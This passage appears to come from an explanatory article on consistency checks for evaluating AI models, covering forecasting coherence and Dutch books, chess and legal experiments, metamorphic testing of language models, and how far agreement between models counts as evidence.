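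GPT-4's 58.8% on Bayes' rule and 10.9% on negation can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. The Bayes score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For example, a model commits a strong violation if one product puts the chance of both events at 40% and the other puts it at 35%.

Random variation between answers explains only a small part of the results. When GPT-3.5 answered the same question four times with identical wording, about 6% of the sets had strong violations, compared with about 30% for paraphrases. Many of its worst negation failures occurred because it missed the word "not", or because it interpreted the question correctly but gave the probability of the original event. These failures reveal little about how it predicts future events.

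The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. With so few questions, these increases are too small to show that the instruction did harm. But the results are not evidence that a model that learns to pass one check becomes more consistent in general.

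People often disagree about the right legal decision but can still agree that one case is worse than another. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and made ten variants of each, five more serious and five less serious. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each suspect should get bail. For 78 suspects (5%), a more serious record led to a more lenient answer or a less serious one to a harsher answer. Only ten of these were switches between yes and no, and the rest involved the answer "undecided". The researchers asked about bail rather than the risk of reoffending because an extra crime could conceivably lower that risk, in which case the expected relation would not hold.

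They suggest that GPT-3.5 did better here than on forecasts because each case consisted of a few facts, to which a model can apply a simple rule. Such a rule can be consistent without being fair, since a judge who denied bail to everyone would always pass the check.

A second legal experiment used a small language model trained to predict whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact seldom changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions and only 7% of its "violation" predictions. As in chess, a targeted search found many more failures than a random one, though here the targeted search relied on the model's internals.

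### Newer models

These experiments date from 2023, and their language models are long out of date. Newer models do better on simple relations but still fail sometimes.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. One question is whether cats are mammals, and one of its reformulations is whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for 60.3% of them. If it had a 98.9% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, it would have got all five right about 95% of the time. Almost all of its answers stayed the same when a question changed from active to passive voice, so the logical rewriting caused the drop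 in accuracy. o4-mini, an older model trained to reason, got all five versions right 96.9% of the time.

Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4 mini's score to 85.4% but left the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. The larger model improved greatly on stacked negations, but on 250 questions about "all" and "some" it answered "cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong each time. Gu and Chen scored the answers against a key, so their measure needs labels.

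*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to linked statements. In all three model families it tested, consistency on implication and on transitivity (if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C) often fell as models grew. The paper warns against concluding that larger models reason worse overall.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked twelve models to compare every pair in a set, such as which of two events came first or which of two American cities lies further east. They counted how many answers would have to change for all of them to fit a single order. Scores run from 0% (no contradictions) to 100% (the worst possible). DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored between 1% and 10% on three sets of dates and about 1% or less on maps. Several small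 models scored above 80% on maps. In another test, on a family tree, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

In chess, general-purpose language models are far less consistent than engines. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having them rate 500 pawnless positions before and after the board was rotated 180 degrees. Each model's two ratings were within three pawns' worth of each other for at most 10.6% of the positions. In 818 answers, a model rejected the rotated position, wrongly claiming that one side had more than one king. Only one of the six models used reasoning in this test.

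Hu and colleagues also found that it matters how a study treats missing answers. DeepSeek's average gap on rotated boards was calculated from only 32 of the 500 pairs, because in the other pairs it declined to answer or announced a forced mate for at least one board. A model that refuses difficult questions can look consistent if the evaluator counts only the pairs it answers.

### Questions around a known fact

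Relations such as negation produce questions close to the original. A wider check uses questions about related facts, much as Chen and colleagues searched for the numbers next to 25. Someone who really knows who held an office in 2012 will probably know other things about that person's career.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that an open-weight Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all thirty attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong name, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. Its perfect self-consistency had not shown how easily misleading context could change its answers.

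They then wrote roughly eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts and measured how often four models answered them correctly. Among the facts that a model had repeated perfectly, they compared the 35% whose related questions it answered best and the 35% whose related questions it answered worst. When other agents pressed a wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% in the better group and 28.8% in the worse one. The other three models' accuracy fell by 11% to 19% in the better group and 23% to 28% in the worse one.

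This score can't be computed without known answers, because it counts correct answers to the related questions. Nearly every answer in the comparison was right to begin with, so the study shows that surrounding knowledge makes a right answer harder to dislodge, but not that it separates right answers from wrong ones. A label-free version would have to test whether the related answers are compatible with each other, and a model's false beliefs can be compatible too. Lin and colleagues imagine a model that puts every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre.

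### False alarms and missed mistakes

In the largest study on ordinary language tasks, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations. The models violated a relation in 18% of the tests on average. The researchers examined 967 violations by hand and judged that only 62% showed a real fault and the rest were false alarms.

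Most of the false alarms came from badly built pairs. One automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made a question about the capital of Chile unrecognisable. Others came from comparing answers. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", and a program that allows only one relation between the two will report a contradiction. The museum question in the table above also goes wrong if the museum opens on the first Monday of each month. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) describes this as a general difficulty of the method, since a relation may not apply to some inputs.

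Cho and colleagues had labels for the original questions, which makes it possible to work out what a pass was worth:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

About 83% of the correct answers passed, but so did about 73% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, and a pass raised the chance that an answer was correct from 63% to 66%. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because the automatic marking will have counted some correct answers as wrong. These figures also average over many weak relations, such as adding spaces or swapping letters, which are unlikely to change a model's wrong answer.

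Additional questions can help identify which of the conflicting answers is wrong. If a model's forecasts for five successive years rise steadily except for one, that one is the most likely to be wrong. When Lin and colleagues changed as few answers as possible to remove all contradictions, they could recover the true order if mistakes were sparse. If most of the answers are wrong, the same procedure will replace the few right ones with wrong ones. Finding the cause of an error is even harder. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failed test in ordinary software leads to a particular place in the code, whereas a language model's fault may lie anywhere in billions of parameters.

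Some wrong answers still satisfy the logical relation being tested. If a museum is open, a system that reverses every yes-or-no answer will say that it is not open and that it is closed. These answers are consistent, so the system passes every negation test even though it is always wrong. A forecaster who swaps the probabilities of an event and its opposite, reporting 80% for one that should be 20% and 20% for the other, also passes, because the two still add up to 100%.

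An implication test can expose a system that reverses every probability. Suppose the correct probabilities of a recession by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2028 are 20% and 35%. Reversed, they become 80% and 65%, which is inconsistent because a recession by the earlier deadline is also a recession by the later one. Combining different kinds of relations therefore helps, but some mistakes pass several checks at once. Lin and colleagues found that many models made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91 degrees. A model that always ignored the minus sign would order all American cities consistently, but with east and west swapped.

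### When the system is stronger than its judge

A violation sets a minimum for the size of a mistake. If Leela rates a board at 0.6 and an equivalent board at 0.1, even someone weak at chess can tell that at least one rating is off by 0.25 or more. Passing the tests doesn't limit how large a mistake could be. If 400,000 random positions had produced no violations, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 130,000 such positions would produce one. But that limit would apply only to contradictions, not to mistakes in general, and only to positions chosen in the same way.

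Stockfish, another chess engine, shows that violation rates can track ability only loosely. Fluri and colleagues tested a version that rates positions with a neural network and an older one that uses handwritten rules, adjusting the amount of search until each played about as well as Leela. The rating changed by more than 0.25 after the recommended move in 5.1% of positions with the network and 1.6% with the older rules. To reach that strength, the older version had to search about fifty times as many nodes. When the researchers cut its search to the same level as the network's, it played much worse than the network version, but its violation rate on this test was 4.4%, still slightly lower than the network's. On rotated boards, however, it did far worse than the network.

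Consistency tracked accuracy better among the six language models that Hu and colleagues tested. With the rotated boards excluded, ranking the models by consistency gave the same order as ranking them by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two swapped places. These models vary widely in how well they judge positions, and all of them judge poorly compared with an engine. A low violation rate may help distinguish a bad judge from a mediocre one but be of little use for telling which of two excellent judges is better.

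Some violations also depend on how much time the engine is given to search. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier study that found deviations in Stockfish for every relation it tried, on more than 40,000 positions. Researchers who repeated the study with deeper searches found the engine much more consistent, and reported that the differences disappeared beyond some depth for every position.

Fluri and colleagues conclude that a model which violates a check cannot be trusted to be absolutely correct, which follows logically. They go further when they call such flaws a major barrier to trusting current models with critical decisions, and when they call GPT-4's forecasts inherently untrustworthy. But Leela violates all four of their checks and still beats every human. A player who wanted advice on a move would do better to ask Leela than a grandmaster, whose own ratings of positions might well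 be less consistent, though the study did not test any human players.

Forecasts can be useful even when they contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and its opposite a 30% chance, and the event happens. The Brier scores of the two forecasts average 0.065. Someone who gives both a 50% chance is consistent but scores 0.25, which is worse.

How much a violation matters depends on its size, how much harm a single mistake can do, and who chooses the questions. In chess, a mistaken rating may lose a game, and only if the opponent can exploit it, while each mistake in a bail hearing may put someone in jail. Failures that are otherwise rare become common when an opponent looks for them. KataGo, a Go program, is also stronger than any human, but Hu and colleagues note that researchers trained programs that defeat it by luring it into serious blunders.

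## Testing whether probability forecasts fit together

Forecasting is the best-developed use of consistency checks because the outcomes usually become known later. Researchers can test whether a set of forecasts fits together, then later check whether the forecasters who contradicted themselves most were also the least accurate. Probability theory also supplies the relations that forecasts must satisfy, and a theorem from 1937 covers all of them.

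### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose a system gives a 35% chance that a recession will begin before the end of 2028 and a 45% chance that one will begin before the end of 2027. If these are the prices in cents of bets that pay $1, a trader can guarantee a profit of at least 10 cents by buying the bet on the later deadline for 35 cents and selling the bet on the earlier one for 45 cents. If no recession begins by the end of 2028, neither bet pays and the trader keeps the 10 cents. If one begins by the end of 2027, both bets pay and the payments cancel, so the profit is again 10 cents. If one begins during 2028, only the bet the trader bought pays, and the profit is $1.10.

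A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who accepts them all at odds matching their own probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and credits Bruno de Finetti with the term "coherent" for probabilities that allow no Dutch book. According to de Finetti's theorem, probabilities are coherent exactly when they could all come from one probability distribution.

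In symbols, let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities that a forecaster states for events E₁, …, Eₙ. A trader places a stake bᵢ on each event, or a negative stake to bet against it. Each bet costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens. For any one outcome, let xᵢ be 1 if Eᵢ happens and 0 if it does not. The trader's profit is then

b₁(x₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(xₙ − pₙ).

A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes this sum positive in every possible outcome. By the theorem, no such stakes exist if and only if we can give the possible outcomes nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so that every pᵢ equals the total weight of the outcomes in which Eᵢ happens. This is impossible in the recession example, because a recession by the end of 2027 would need a weight of 45%, and a recession that begins during 2028 would then need a weight of −10%.

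If suitable weights exist, the weighted average of each xᵢ is pᵢ, so the trader's profit has a weighted average of zero and cannot be positive in every outcome. The rest of the proof shows that if no such weights exist, some set of stakes makes a profit in every outcome.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked a model how far a stock would move the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation and 0.3833 to a rise of less than one. When asked separately about the two ranges together, it gave 0.8167, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a unit of each narrow bet for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a unit of the wide bet for 0.2722. If the return lands in either range, one of the purchased bets pays exactly what the trader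 owes on the wide bet, and if it lands outside both, nobody owes anything. The trader keeps the difference, about 0.011 per unit staked, in every case.

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as the largest profit, per unit of total stake, that a trader can guarantee in this way. This number is also the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent set. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 would make the three fit, and no smaller adjustment would. Since the true probabilities must be coherent, at least one of the three answers is wrong by 0.011 or more.

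The betting argument is best read as a way to find and measure contradictions, because a Dutch book does not mean that anyone will lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and that someone who took the opposite side of every bet would give that person a sure gain. Coherence can also be too strict a standard. A person who doesn't know whether a complicated mathematical statement is true may reasonably give it a probability of 50%, even though logic settles the matter and any probability other than 0% or 100% allows a Dutch book.

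### What coherence guarantees about accuracy

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total Brier penalty in every possible outcome. They also prove that no set of forecasts has a lower penalty than a coherent set in every outcome. Both results hold for every other continuous scoring rule under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe.

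In the recession example, changing both forecasts to 40% is enough. These are the sums of the two squared errors:

| What happens | Forecasts of 45% and 35% | Forecasts of 40% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| A recession begins by the end of 2027 | 0.725 | 0.720 |
| A recession begins during 2028 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| No recession begins by the end of 2028 | 0.325 | 0.320 |

The new pair scores better in all three cases, but only slightly in two of them. It is also strange because it leaves no chance that a recession will begin during 2028. The guarantee covers only the total, so correcting incoherent forecasts can make some of them worse. If a recession begins by the end of 2027, for example, the forecast for 2027 was better at 45% than at 40%. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found that such a correction raised a model's accuracy on pairs of opposite statements but lowered it on pairs of paraphrases.

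### From selected checks to a complete test

A model that passes a negation check may still fail an implication check, so a tester who picks relations one at a time can't know whether the model would fail the next one. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that de Finetti's theorem solves this problem. It is a representation theorem, a type of result showing that behaviour obeys certain rules if and only if it fits some well-defined objective, in this case a probability distribution. Ordinary checks use one direction of this equivalence. A coherent forecaster must pass them, so a failure shows incoherence. The other direction gives a pass a definite meaning, because if no Dutch book exists against a set of answers, some distribution fits them all, and no further test of the same answers can find an incoherence.

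Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, finds the best Dutch book from the stated probabilities and a table showing which events happen in each outcome. A tester who generates the questions from such a table knows all the logical links between them in advance.

Passing every check shows only that a model's answers to the questions asked are coherent, and its answer to one more question may be inconsistent with them. Andrews also stresses that a coherent set of answers could come from any probability distribution. Neither coherence nor good calibration on many events guarantees the other. For example, events that a coherent model rates at 70% may happen only 40% of the time. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether coherent forecasters tend to be accurate.

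### Ten checks and their link with accuracy

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The study used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets and 1,000 that a language model had generated, mostly from news articles. The outcomes became known between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

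The researchers had a language model turn these questions into sets of linked ones, then used a further query to reject sets in which the intended relation did not hold. They also favoured related events, to avoid questions such as how SpaceX's value depends on Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets, with each question asked in a separate query.

Like Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by a guaranteed profit. A bookmaker who never changed the prices would lose without limit, so Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine an automated bookmaker whose prices move with each trade. A trader who moves the price of a bet from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not. When a forecaster gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the largest profit the trader can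 guarantee is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

with natural logarithms. If p and q add up to 1, the sum inside the logarithm is 1 and V is zero. If they are 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns 0.01 whether or not the event happens.

The researchers count a check as failed if V is 0.01 or more, which corresponds to giving two parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same election. They allow smaller gaps because a forecaster that answers 48% on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful. The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their V is 0.057, almost six times as high. The 89% forecast implies an 11% chance of the opposite event, which is 11 times the 1% forecast.

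The table shows the ten checks and how strongly the forecasters' average violations correlated with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more incoherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
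| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and at least A plus B minus 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as A or B alone, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
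| Double conditional | A times "B if A" times "C if A and B" equals "A, B and C" | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the average of "A if B" and "A if not B", weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure compares each gap with the random error a careful forecaster might make. With this measure, the correlations for all ten checks together were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

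These figures come from at most 14 forecasters. The researchers excluded those that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have made the result look better than it should. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.87, and −0.36 would be compatible with no relation. Several forecasters also share a model, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 0.92 would be hard to explain by chance alone, but it is the highest of many correlations the researchers calculated.

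Paleka and colleagues add that more capable models may simply be both more consistent and better at forecasting. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a benchmark unrelated to forecasting. The correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks combined. A user who already knows how capable the models are may therefore learn little more from the combined score. The two conditional checks correlated clearly more strongly with the Brier scores than MMLU did on both sets of questions.

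Comparing one model before and after training partly avoids this problem. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast cut its violations on the same ten checks by 15%, although its consistency on negation got worse.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date from the second half of 2025, they showed the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, split at one standard deviation below zero, zero, and one standard deviation above zero. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and the models gave a probability for each event in a separate session. Including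 all its variations, the study collected 365,100 answers.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of that. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent at 0.199, about a hundred times as much. On average, at least one of its 14 probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by Brier score and by coherence largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

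Coherence also separated the models with far less data. The difference in coherence was statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for the Brier score. The Brier score depends on what the stocks happened to do on 50 dates. A label-free measure avoids this dependence, because two answers can contradict each other regardless of how the stocks perform.

The narrow range of Brier scores probably reflects the difficulty of predicting stock returns more than the abilities of the models. If next-day returns followed a bell curve, even a forecaster who knew its exact shape would average about 0.205 on these 14 questions. When models can predict little beyond how often each range usually occurs, they do worse mainly by departing from those frequencies, and answers that depart in different directions will contradict each other. This may be why the correlation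 is so high. On questions about elections or wars, some models have relevant information that others lack, and a coherent model without it could do much worse than a less coherent model that has it. The study covers only stock returns, so it cannot settle this. Some of the models' training data may also include the dates in question, which could have improved their Brier scores.

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes answers incoherent. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five runs. Someone who only repeated each question would have judged the model very stable and missed the contradictions between its answers.

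The researchers tested the effect of adding one of seven short, irrelevant notes from the person asking, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, some by about a factor of ten. In one of the two most harmful notes, the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. If such a note pulls every answer towards 70%, it raises both the estimated chance that a stock will rise and the estimated chance that it will not, so the two add up to more than 100%. Incoherence also rose substantially when the prompt gave useful information by naming the company and including a recent headline about it.

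When the researchers asked all 14 questions in a single query, incoherence almost disappeared. A model that sees the whole list can make the numbers add up before it answers, so passing the check this way may show only that it can do the arithmetic. Asking the questions in separate sessions tests whether the model arrives at compatible estimates each time. It is also closer to how people use these systems, since different users ask different questions.

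### Why results depend on the questions

Language models' forecasts seem almost entirely coherent on Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark with questions from the prediction market Kalshi. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models two consistency scores. One measures how often a model's probabilities are in the right order when one outcome implies another, as a bitcoin price above $220,000 implies a price above $200,000. The other measures how often the probabilities add up to about 100% when exactly one of several outcomes must occur, as when one team will win a championship. The models scored 0.90 to 0.999 on order and 0.993 to 0.996 on totals. Yang and colleagues conclude that most models' logical consistency is already reliable.

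A year earlier, Paleka and colleagues had found that OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of its negation checks. The models on Prophet Arena were mostly newer, but the tests were also easier. Each model forecast all the outcomes of an event from one shared context, so it could make the probabilities add up to 100%, much as GPT-OSS-120B did with its list of 14. For a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, GPT-4o gave 70% to a Madrid win, 20% to a draw and 10% to an Al Hilal win. The context also included current market prices, which add up to nearly 100%, so a model that stayed near them would be nearly coherent too. Neither score involves conditional probabilities, which had tracked accuracy best in the earlier study.

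The totals check can hardly rank the models, because almost all of them pass it. DeepSeek-R1 had the best totals score but the worst Brier score, 0.303, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. The order score varied more, but across the 21 models its rank correlation with accuracy works out at only about 0.24, too low to distinguish from chance.

Results also depend on the number of questions and how closely they are linked. Under Andrews and Sarkar's measure, adding a question can never lower the guaranteed profit, because a trader can ignore the new bet. When they added questions about how two stocks would move together, incoherence rose. It was also higher for closely linked questions than for an equal number of loosely linked ones. Comparing a figure of 0.002 for one model with 0.004 for another therefore means little unless both answered the same questions by the same method.

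### Coherent forecasters and correct forecasts

Coherence can help rank forecasters, but it does not show that any particular forecast is right.

The first forecaster answers 50% to every question. It passes seven of the ten checks, including the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks that Paleka and colleagues mention. It fails the "but" check, because 50% plus 50% is not 50%, and both conditional checks, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. The three checks it fails also tracked accuracy best on the news questions. With so few forecasters, that may be a coincidence, but it makes sense that passing a check is weak evidence of skill if a forecaster can do it without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues expect a forecaster without a consistent picture of the world to struggle to pass many kinds of checks.

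Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster that would pass all of these checks despite its absurd certainty that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It gives 100% to every event that includes this outcome and 0% to every other event. All its answers come from one probability distribution, so no Dutch book exists against it, whatever questions it is asked. Unless the stock rose by at least one standard deviation, it would get eight of the 14 questions about a stock's next day completely wrong, for a Brier score of 0.57.

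Consistency checks are even less useful for judging a single forecast, because every probability from 0% to 100% belongs to some coherent set. A forecaster could coherently give a 20% chance of a recession before the end of 2027 and a 35% chance before the end of 2028, but could also give 2% and 5%, or 80% and 90%. Further questions can expose a contradiction in one of these sets. If they don't, choosing among the three requires evidence about the economy.

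The correlations in these studies also compare whole forecasters, each averaged over many questions, so they do not show that a single forecaster's passing forecasts are more accurate than its failing ones. Someone choosing between two systems with no track record has some reason to prefer the more coherent one, provided both answered the same linked questions in separate sessions. Someone who has already chosen a system gains much less from learning that a 35% forecast from it passed every check.

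Ranking forecasters without labels would be most useful for distant events, but the link between coherence and accuracy is untested there. Andrews and Sarkar measured GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence on stock returns two, five and ten years ahead at between 0.007 and 0.008, but nobody can score those forecasts yet. In 2024 Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, failed 7% of the consequence checks, 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones. Many of the questions have a deadline of 1 January 2028, so the first answers are little more than a year away. The researchers ran only that forecaster on the set, so testing whether coherence predicts accuracy over several years will require others to record forecasts before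 the questions resolve.

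## When agreement between models counts as evidence

If two forecasting systems both give a 35% chance of a recession, their agreement can make that number more trustworthy. The second forecast adds no evidence, though, if both systems took the number from the same newspaper article.

### Two models and a yes-or-no question

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, meaning that each model is equally likely to be wrong whether the other is right or wrong. Both are then right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, the models also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 68% of the questions. Their shared answer is right on 64/68, or 94%, of the questions where they agree.

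Models that tend to fail on the same questions are both wrong more often than 4% of the time. To work out how often, let X₁ be 1 when the first model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define X₂ in the same way for the second model. The mean of X₁ is p₁, and its standard deviation is √(p₁(1 − p₁)). The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its mean is the probability that both are wrong. The error correlation r is the difference between that probability and p₁p₂, divided by the two standard deviations. Solving for the probability gives

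P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues use this formula for false claims that two models both accept. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In the example, the square root is 0.16, so P(both wrong) is 0.04 + 0.16r. The probability that both are right is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + P(both wrong), or 0.64 + 0.16r.

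| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Models agree | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 60% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 10% | 81% | 87% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

At a correlation of 1, the second model repeats every answer of the first, so agreement leaves the probability that an answer is right at 80%. At −0.25, the lowest value possible with these error rates, the models never fail together, so agreement would prove an answer right. Agreement becomes more common and less informative from the top of the table to the bottom.

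The odds that the first model's answer is correct start at 4 to 1. An independent second model gives the same answer to 80% of the questions that the first gets right and to 20% of those it gets wrong. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 16 to 1. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, these rates are 88% and 52%, and the ratio drops to 1.7. Disagreement then reveals only 48% of the first model's mistakes, compared with 80% if the errors were independent.

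Two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so P(both wrong) is at most min(p₁, p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both models fail on 0.5% of the questions, but with the same individual error rates they could both fail on up to 5%.

At that limit, agreement makes the stronger model's answer slightly less likely to be right. The weaker model makes all of the stronger one's mistakes and some of its own, so the stronger model is right whenever they disagree. The two agree on 95% of the questions and are both right on 90%, so a shared answer is right 94.7% of the time, while the stronger model is right on 95% of all questions.

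### Many wrong answers, or one tempting one

When a question has several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their errors are independent, and each model's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. Both models are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, but they pick the same wrong option on only a third of that 4%, or 1.3% of all questions. A shared answer is therefore right 98% of the time (64/65.3), compared with 94% when there is only one wrong option. For an AIME problem, which has 999 possible wrong answers, the figure would be above 99.99% under the same assumptions.

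Mistakes rarely fall so evenly. If a model that errs picks the wrong options with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, two such models match with probability q₁² + q₂² + q₃². This is a third when the options are equally popular and 1 when every mistake falls on one of them. The table shows how often a shared answer is right for different patterns of mistakes:

| Where the mistakes fall | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 1 |
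|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on three options | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| 80% on one option, 10% on each of the others | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| All on one option | 94% | 87% | 80% |

If every mistake is the same wrong answer, a four-option question has no advantage over a yes-or-no question. The right-hand column also shows that error correlation is only part of what matters, because two models that always fail on the same questions still expose many of each other's mistakes when their wrong answers differ. Althoubi's index measured the same kind of concentration of mistakes on one answer within a single model.

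### Condorcet's jury theorem

With more than two models, a user can take the majority answer. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the first result on majority voting in 1785 (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote. If the votes are independent and every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. The group needs an odd number of members or a coin toss to break ties. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, a majority of five 94% and a majority of nine 98%.

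If p, the probability that each voter is right, is exactly one half, the majority does no better than a coin flip, however many voters there are. If p is below one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches zero as voters are added. If the votes are not independent, adding voters may help very little. For example, if everyone copies one person, the majority of a thousand voters is only as likely to be right as that person.

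Votes can also be dependent without any copying. Suppose 80% of the questions are easy, and each model gets them right 95% of the time, while the other 20% are misleading, and each model gets them right only 20% of the time. Each model is right 80% of the time overall, and the models answer independently on each question. But a majority of three is right only 81.5% of the time, and a majority of nine 80.4%. As the group grows, the majority gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy approaches 80%. The error correlation between any two of these models is 0.56.

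Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that Condorcet's two conditions are in fundamental tension, and the example shows how this tension can arise. The votes are independent only if we consider easy and misleading questions separately, but then the voters are no better than chance on the misleading ones. If we mix the questions, the voters are good enough on average, but their votes are no longer independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann also criticise the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

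### Independent witnesses

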